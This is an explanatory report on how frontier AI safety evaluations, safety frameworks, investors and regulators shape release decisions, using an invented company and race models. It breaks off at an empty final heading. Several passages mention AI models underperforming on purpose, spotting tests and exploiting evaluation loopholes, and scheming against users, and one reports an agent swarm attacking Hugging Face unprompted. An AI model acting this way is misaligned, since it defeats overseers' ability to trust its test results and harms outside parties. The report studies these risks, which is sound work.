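# How frontier AI safety evaluations, release decisions, investors and regulators influence one another

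## How a safety evaluation reaches a release decision

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write text and software, answer questions at the level of a specialist and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies develop them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Before releasing a new model, these developers usually run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The developers say that the results govern the release decision, which is whether to release the model fully, release it only to selected users, add safeguards first, delay it or cancel it. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, restricting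 who may use it or protecting it against theft.

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states in advance which dangers they test for, which results they count as serious and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and, according to the UK government, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies signed later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first legal duties came from the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply to makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and California's Senate Bill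 53, which in January 2026 began requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that hope to sell the model. A test result may hold back a release, but the wish to release may therefore also affect what the company tests, how rigorously it tests and which results it considers acceptable for release.

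### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development until they are. Capability X is called the capability threshold.

The same primer gives a biological and chemical example. A model reaches the threshold if it can coach a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store its weights where terrorists are highly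 unlikely to obtain them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its refusals.

People who disagree about how near the danger is can sign the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Protections are required only when the capability arrives, so someone who expects it next year also expects the protections then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to do little more than some testing. The obvious weakness is that a rival may not sign. The Carnegie Endowment primer accepts that early voluntary commitments may contain an escape clause for that case. A clause that makes a developer's obligations depend on what rival developers do is called a competitor clause.

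METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks of December 2025.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Accountability | Who checks that staff follow the framework | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 |
| Weight security | How it will prevent theft of the model | 11 |
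| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for new protections | 9 |
| Halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | That it will test for the most the model can do | 7 |

Elicitation, in the last row, is the effort made during a test to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A reassuring result is worth little without it, and five of the twelve frameworks lacked a commitment to it. But all twelve developers had provided for changing their own rules. A silent revision is a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

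Most thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and deploy them. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, relative to the tools available in 2021. Somebody has to decide what counts as significant or meaningful. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, and that a threshold often becomes clear only from what the developer chose to do.

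### One evaluation, from task to release

Alder, an invented company, has just trained a model and hopes to sell access to it in eight weeks. The numbers in this example are also invented.

Alder's safety researchers start by choosing the harm to test for. With advice from biosecurity specialists, they settle on the model coaching a novice through producing a known pathogen. They can't test this directly, because volunteers would have to try to make the pathogen. They need stand-ins, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls proxy tasks. The expensive options are laboratory trials with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties. Cheaper ones are question sets drawn from conversations between novices and a human expert, or plain written questions about biology. Alder's researchers pick 200 troubleshooting questions and one small laboratory trial. Human specialists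 average 60 percent on the questions, and the researchers set the warning line at 55 percent to leave a buffer in case the model is more capable than its score suggests.

An evaluation team runs the questions on a version of the model that has had no refusal training. With plain prompts, the model scores 48 percent. The team then spends three weeks on elicitation, adding a search tool, allowing several attempts at each question and training the model further on similar problems. The score rises to 63 percent. If Alder's managers had allowed only three days for this work, the model might well have stayed under the line without anyone lying.

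In the laboratory trial, twenty untrained volunteers work with the model and twenty use only a search engine. None of the forty completes the whole procedure, though those with the model get further on average. The team writes up the results of the question tests and the trial, and a committee of senior staff must decide whether the model has reached the threshold in Alder's framework, "significant help to a novice". The question results suggest that it has, but the trial is inconclusive. The committee cannot rule out that the model can give such help, so it treats the threshold as crossed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several real developers reasoned this way in 2025 and released models with additional safeguards.

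The "then" half of the commitment now applies, so Alder's engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a classifier (a second model that screens requests and answers), monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and tighten security around the weights. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tests them for two weeks and finds three ways through. The engineers close two and rely on account monitoring to catch the third. The committee judges this good enough and sends its recommendation to the chief executive, who decides whether to release the model. By then the chief executive also knows that a rival will launch within a fortnight and has an estimate of what another month would cost. Alder releases the model to the public with the classifier running, and gives vetted biologists a version with fewer restrictions.

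Laboratory work produced the two scores. People at Alder used their judgement for every other step: which harm to test for, which proxy to use, where to set the warning line, how many weeks to spend on elicitation, how to interpret an ambiguous trial and whether the safeguards were adequate.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

All twenty of Alder's volunteers failed, but there would be about a 12 percent chance of that (0.9²⁰) even if the model gave each novice a 10 percent chance of success, the level in the Carnegie Endowment example. Alder would need 29 volunteers, all of them failing, to bring that probability below 5 percent, and 299 to exclude a 1 percent chance per novice in the same way. The committee would have learned more from a single volunteer who completed the procedure with the model's help than it did from all the failures. Positive results can also mislead,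 since a model may have memorised answers to questions that resemble its training data, but a tester can check for that with fresh questions.

The arithmetic accounts only for bad luck in sampling. Barnett and Thiergart list three further assumptions needed to infer that a model is safe because it failed a proxy task. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm, the proxy task must be a prerequisite for the dangerous one, and elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, must have been adequate. Barnett and Thiergart consider the last assumption defensible for misuse by people, because evaluators can work with an unrestricted model and train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. They see no present way to defend it for a model acting on its own, partly because such a model might underperform on purpose.

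Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may change how the model behaves. Evaluation gaming is a broader term for when a developer or a model obtains a favourable result without the property the test is meant to show.

### Testing before and after safeguards

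Alder tested its model without safeguards and then with them. The first test measures how much harm the model could do if every protection failed, for instance if someone stole the weights. The second measures whether the protections work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report both results, and found that most reported only one.

Bowen and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. The models had similar knowledge of hazardous chemistry, each answering 70 to 75 percent of a standard question set correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. A knowledge test alone would have rated the two as equally dangerous. The researchers had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild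 enough not to trigger refusals, and they describe the exercise as a proof of concept.

If a low score on the first test suggests a model is safe because it knows too little, nobody learns whether its safeguards would hold on a more knowledgeable successor.

### Three separate decisions

A developer makes three decisions about a model, in order: whether to train it, whether to deploy it internally for the company's own work, and whether to release it to the public. Internal deployment may begin before any public release. The risks also begin before release, because thieves can steal a model that no customer has ever used, and a model with access to the company's own systems can do damage there.

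Safety frameworks set different requirements for development and deployment. Under the OpenAI framework that METR compared, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, regardless of release plans. In practice, companies can also make decisions about training, release and internal research separately. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model and delayed the general release of some others while continuing smaller internal research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

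### Who can see what, and who can act

Developers see nearly everything, including the raw scores, the unreleased models and the failed safeguards. They also make all three decisions. The public usually gets a system card, which is a document summarising the tests that is issued with the model.

Outside evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them, which can be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Outside evaluators can advise, publish or refuse to take part, but they cannot stop a release. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's.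 Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026).

Investors mostly see the accounts and whatever the company publishes about its models. They can supply or withhold money, buy or sell shares and, where their shares carry votes, choose directors. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its market value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled near $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

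Regulators see what the law requires developers to hand over, and some governments run institutes that test models by agreement with the companies. Depending on the jurisdiction, a regulator may demand documents, impose fines or order a model off the market. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's legislative proposals would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release.

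### Feedback loops

These parties react to one another, and some reactions end up affecting the party that started them. This is called a feedback loop, and a reinforcing loop is one that enlarges the original change. Suppose that Alder cuts its testing from eight weeks to five and launches early. A rival loses customers, so it cuts its own testing and launches ahead of Alder's next model. Alder's managers then look for another week to save. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of this sort of race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives.

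A balancing loop counteracts a change. Suppose the shorter tests miss a dangerous flaw and someone exploits it. Customers leave, legislators summon the chief executive, and Alder goes back to eight weeks of testing. But the correction starts only after the harm, and the pressure fades as people forget the incident.

Both kinds of loop can operate at once, and people who follow the industry disagree about which prevails. Some think a safety-minded competitor raises standards for all, because rivals copy whatever attracts staff and customers. Others think commercial pressure gradually lowers standards, even at careful companies. Still others think governments must set the limits, since no company can bind its rivals. These groups disagree on five questions. Do evaluation results change what developers release? Do developers keep to their thresholds when a model approaches them? Can an evaluation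 stay accurate once a release depends on it? Do investors reward caution or speed? Do laws and government testing correct the process?

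## The view that a safety-minded competitor raises standards for all

Dario Amodei has long argued that one careful company can make its rivals more careful, and he gives this as the reason for founding Anthropic. He calls the process a "race to the top". In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that the phrase means a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and market-like forces then induce other companies to adopt them. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Two months earlier, he had described the aim as making safety something AI companies compete on.

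This view is a claim about the whole industry. Amodei's standard is whether the total risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Good conduct at Anthropic is therefore not enough, and rivals must also behave better, at least partly because of Anthropic.

The argument has five steps:

1. A company builds models at or near the frontier, so rivals have a reason to watch it and match it.
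2. It adopts a safety practice and shows that a company can afford it.
3. Recruits, customers and journalists reward the company for the practice.
4. Rivals adopt the practice so as not to lose out.
5. Governments write the practice into law, which binds the companies that held back.

Amodei does not number the steps, and the last comes mostly from Anthropic's hopes for its first safety framework.

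### How recruits carry a practice to rivals

Amodei's most specific example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice (he calls it X). When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Because nobody coordinates this, he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it.

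Suppose that Alder, the invented company from the previous section, loses six recruits in a year to a competitor that lets outside evaluators study its unreleased models, and all six mention the evaluators when they decline Alder's offer. Alder's safety staff may have asked for the same arrangement for years, but now they can weigh its drawbacks against six unfilled posts.

The account is plausible, but it rests on Amodei's word, and he names neither a practice nor a company that changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in December 2026 that anyone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and so has a reason to praise its safety practices whatever they think of them. Rivals may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. The mechanism could still work while rivals believe what candidates tell them, but it would stop once a company dropped such a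 practice and found that it could hire just as well.

Customers sometimes reward competitors for not copying a safety practice. Anthropic's models have strict filters against biological misuse, which also block some legitimate research. Amodei discussed the filters in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety policy, and wrote that competitors sometimes try to win customers from Anthropic by advertising their own models as more permissive. thezvi reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

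### What Anthropic says its first policy achieved

Anthropic put this argument into practice with its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. In February 2026 the company issued a third version, which dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and published an assessment of how the original had worked (Anthropic, 2026).

The company had hoped that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as launch requirements, and that other developers would write similar policies. It had also hoped that rivals and governments would be convinced of the danger once a model crossed a capability threshold, and that governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protections too demanding for one company.

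Anthropic says the policy changed its own conduct and that of some rivals. The company developed classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and in May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the 2023 announcement, and some companies have built similar classifiers. Anthropic also believes the principles behind these policies helped inform laws in California and New York, as well as the European Union's code of practice.

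The policy did much less to create agreement about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported also produced ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. Meanwhile, governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness.

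Some later protections may be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". So Anthropic has shown that a company can put in place the safeguards for moderately dangerous models, but it warns that this may not hold for more dangerous ones. Anthropic was also assessing itself, and it had an interest in reporting both successes, which support its strategy, and failures, which help explain why it loosened the policy.

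### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

The best evidence that rivals imitate a safety-minded company is that eleven other developers have published safety frameworks since Anthropic did. Anthropic supplied the first working example, but it did not come up with the idea alone, and others were already promoting it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says the evaluator had been consulting with several parties on such policies, and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

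Governments were also asking for safety policies. In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading developers to set out theirs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all done so by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. An accompanying government paper proposed that companies state in advance what level of dangerous capability would make them slow down or pause. The Seoul commitments then added a deadline of the next summit, in France, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the 2026 blog post *Two Anthropics*, Dubach points out that this shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks resemble one another.

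The two explanations overlap. The British government noted in its announcement that several companies were already implementing such policies, and a minister can more easily ask for something that already exists. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced some rivals through governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which followed within months, are more likely to have imitated Anthropic directly. For the nine other developers on METR's list, the promise made in Seoul explains at least as much as Anthropic's example does.

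A clearer case came in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would too. But OpenAI also had its own reason to accept them, because that summer a swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

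Developers other than Anthropic also set examples. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had improved over time. It proposed the figures as a way to measure the pace of progress and called on other developers to publish theirs, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*. If rivals do, that would support the idea that companies can compete on safety but weaken the case that a company founded for that purpose has to lead.

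### Copying a document and copying a practice

A framework is much easier to write than to follow, yet by METR's count at least eight of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published one by December 2025. The twelve frameworks also cover different dangers. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but not biological weapons. Meta's omits the automation of AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include.

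*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks on governance, among other things. Anthropic got 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Amazon 21. One explanation the paper offers is that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to show thorough risk management. If so, imitation is weakest among companies that have yet to reach the frontier, though some may reach it later.

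Those scores measure written commitments, which companies do not always keep. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the British government's institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of the four had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Something similar may be happening with embedded evaluators, a commitment OpenAI copied from Anthropic. In December 2026 thezvi praised both companies for the commitment but judged that neither was giving evaluators the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

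Turning a practice into law can also weaken it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law. Calvin complains that the framework is weaker than Anthropic's own policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

Amodei accepts that his strategy contains a tension. The race to the top works better for the leading company, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Calvin's complaints include computing deals worth $500 billion, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company warning about the race was then winning it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards both greater safety and superintelligence,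 and that it draws its rivals into both races.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models why restraint by one company might achieve little. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stood to gain. Each developer therefore gets all the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. In the main scenario, they get through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

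In Gan's model, if every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent, because the developers would still be racing. That increase is far bigger than anyone has yet achieved by example. Gan also finds that each additional developer makes the others race harder, which counts against founding a new company to improve the rest. But the model's inputs are illustrative, and the 75 percent comes from another group's worked example. The model also leaves out recruits and customers who reward restraint, so it cannot be used to test the mechanism Amodei relies on.

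*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers evidence both for and against this view. Pairs of participants raced over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and were more likely to switch to safe play after their opponent had played safe, as Amodei would hope. But players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, which suggests that a safety-minded company leading the field might push its competitors toward unsafe choices. The results are tentative because the preregistered hypotheses had failed and these patterns came from exploratory analysis. The effect of being ahead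 or behind was also statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis.

The argument also contains a conflict, because a company that pays for an expensive precaution may lose the lead that makes its example influential. METR warned in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. A safety-minded company therefore has a reason to choose precautions that leave its lead intact. Amodei can cite Anthropic as an exception, because it had the first of its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

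### If Anthropic had stayed out

Amodei responds to the charge that Anthropic speeds up AI development by arguing that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The same reasoning applies to less careful companies. If they would have built equally capable models at about the same time, then without Anthropic, AI would have advanced just as fast with one fewer careful developer.

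The strength of this reply depends on how much Anthropic has accelerated other developers, and nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. Every developer, including those Anthropic considers careless, can also say that somebody worse would take its place. The reply is also a better justification for taking part than for leading. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Anthropic went much further after the White House agreement on AI safety of September 2026, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled this better.

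### What would count against the view

Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. If rivals usually matched Anthropic's new capabilities within months but took years to match its safeguards, the company would be doing more to speed up the race than to raise standards.

Another test of this view is whether rivals copy practices that cost them money. Amodei says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier developer to restrict sales to companies controlled from China. Rivals may not have copied this restriction because they disagree that it makes anyone safer. But if they also did not copy Anthropic's stricter biological filters and release delays, and adopted only what was cheap or what a government had asked for, the argument would fail for the precautions that matter most.

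If a developer weakened its safeguards and still hired the people it wanted, that would be evidence against the recruitment mechanism. This is hard for outsiders to check, because only the companies know who declined their offers and the reasons they gave.

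## The view that commercial pressure wears standards down

Amodei's argument depends on a careful company staying careful while it competes. Many critics think it can't, even if no one lies. When a dangerous-capability evaluation goes badly, the developer loses sales and ground to rivals, and that same developer decides what the result means and what to do about it.

Suppose another month of work on safeguards would cost Alder, the invented company, $100 million. Its researchers estimate a one in a thousand chance that releasing now would lead to a disaster costing the world $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, five times the cost of waiting. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and Alder is worth $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. Managers who look only at the company's accounts will release the model, even if they accept every test score.

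The managers are then likely to learn the wrong lesson. If Alder waits, they see lower sales the next quarter, but nobody sees the disaster that waiting may have prevented. If Alder releases the model, nothing terrible follows 999 times in 1,000, and the next committee starts with the impression that the threshold is too strict.

Some people who build these models describe a similar pressure. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported a reply from Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that developers carry on despite the danger because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible companies. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’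 as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported Anthropic's response to Coxon that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Coxon and Anthropic could both be right, since the strongest safeguards in an industry may still be weaker than its researchers want.

### Why evaluations may lose their force

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht considers how such incentives affect evaluations as a basis for policy. He regards evaluations as a cornerstone of good AI policy and leaves their technical merits to others. He worries that politicians will stop taking them into account, and he gives four reasons.

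Many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with the groups that campaign for evaluation requirements, so the campaigners are in effect asking for laws that would give their sister organisations work. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting a Californian AI safety bill, SB 1047, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict ended, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support. He proposes that commercial companies run the tests and that government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the business decide which tests to order. That only helps if developers don't become the evaluators' main customers.

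Evaluators also have a reason to look for dramatic findings. Journalists and social media users respond to news that a model *can* do something frightening, and they respond almost as strongly if it does so in 1 percent of trials as in 50 percent. They give much less attention to the model's propensity, meaning how often it would do so unprompted. Developers can add to this imbalance because they choose which evaluators get access and which results appear in the system card.

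Even when an evaluation is sound, people may disagree about what its result means. Leicht calls this the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Suppose evaluators instruct a model to pursue a goal at any cost and report that it then schemed against its users. Worried readers focus on the scheming, while sceptics focus on the instruction. Leicht thinks both readings can be too simple, because a dangerous ability often comes with ordinary improvement and may never appear in use, but people outside laboratories also give models reckless instructions. When both sides are equally sure, they can't agree on a threshold at which a model is too deceptive to release, so the developer can choose whichever reading it prefers.

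Leicht's last argument is about companies' habit of publishing alarming evaluation results and releasing the models anyway. When he wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass an evaluation before release, and evaluators rarely recommended for or against release. Leicht argues that if the results showed serious present danger, the evaluators should have demanded that the company stop. If the results only showed where the technology was heading, he thinks the alarm was overblown and will make people discount the next one. He imagines an opponent of regulation dismissing a future warning because evaluators worried about o1 and nothing much happened after OpenAI released it. That argument would be easy to make and hard to answer, even though a harmless o1 doesn't refute a warning about its successors.

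To fix this, he proposes that somebody, not necessarily the evaluators, turn each set of results into a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and specify whether the concern is this model or later ones. Outsiders could then count the false alarms.

The argument from habit is the most serious of the four, because every release makes the problem slightly worse, even if each one was reasonable. But it is a prediction, and developers still act on some warnings. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

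### Why a frightening result can sell a product

A model that can find security flaws for a criminal can also find them for a bank that wants to fix them, so a developer that publishes a worrying cyberattack score also shows banks what the model can do. Leicht makes the same point about OpenAI, whose claim to be approaching human-level general intelligence looks stronger when evaluators find that its models can plan and scheme.

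The suspicion that commercial pressure wears safety standards down grew in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued warnings about AI safety while preparing to list their shares. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), experts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had paused training of its most advanced models.

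A sceptical programmer who blogs at Tech Trenches compared the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its launches and financing events. Three days after the company confidentially filed for its listing, its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI building itself. Amodei's September essay on slowing down came ten days before a new Claude model. The blogger admits that this doesn't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic also had so many launches and financing events in 2026 that a warning on almost any date would have fallen near one.

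Coxon, who had already resigned, insisted that the fear was not a "marketing stunt" and that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press. But even a sincere warning can advertise a model, and this is a problem for safety because the company earns most from the advertising if it goes on to sell the model. Leicht worries about this pattern, in which a company has one commercial reason to publish an alarming result and another to release the model anyway.

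### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version of the argument. It models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and precautions slow a team down.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

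A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

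In a hypothetical race, two companies know each other's capabilities. Alder's is 0.9, Birch's is 0.6, and the enmity between them is 0.5. The company with the higher score, capability minus safety, wins. If both take full precautions, a safety level of 1, Alder wins with −0.1 to Birch's −0.4 and its AI is safe. Birch gets a payoff of 0.5 for losing to a company that builds a safe AI. But if Birch cuts its safety to just under 0.7, it wins and its expected payoff is almost 0.7. Alder then cuts its own safety to retake the lead, Birch responds with another cut, and the pattern continues.

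The companies stop cutting safety when Alder's level reaches 0.6. Birch would now have to go below 0.3 to win, and its expected payoff would then be below 0.3. It can get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting Alder win, so it has no reason to cut further. Alder builds the AI, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. Both companies are worse off than under full precautions, with Alder's expected payoff down from 1 to 0.6 and Birch's from 0.5 to 0.3.

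In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The chance of disaster changes quickly with either the lead or enmity.

| Alder's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

In the model, enmity between teams always adds to the danger, and more competitors usually do. Unexpectedly, information also adds to it. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and 67 percent if every team knows everything. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. A leader that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and published evaluation results are one way for it to learn about that rival.

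The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If precautions slowed a company only half as much, perhaps because they attract better researchers, as Amodei claims, Alder could choose complete safety with the same lead and the same enmity. Birch would have to cut its safety below 0.4 to overtake Alder, and would prefer the 0.5 it gets for coming second. So the model is compatible with a race to the top, but much depends on whether customers and recruits really do reward caution.

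The model also assumes that the prize goes to a single winner and that the teams can't respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its two companies earn profits throughout and can speed up, pause or resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable company's technology gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, even though the companies care only about profit.

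Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information. If a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy is dangerous when companies can respond to each other, as real developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether evaluations should be published.

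*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about the United States and China, presents a third, more pessimistic model. Each side races even though it expects racing to leave it worse off, because letting the other side win would be worse still. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this model because they don't change those payoffs.

Nobody has measured enmity or the risk of disaster, so none of these models can predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do. But they do suggest that if developers grow used to alarming results and come to think the risk is low, they will behave like the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, where racing is the only outcome.

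### The charge that Anthropic's promises gave way

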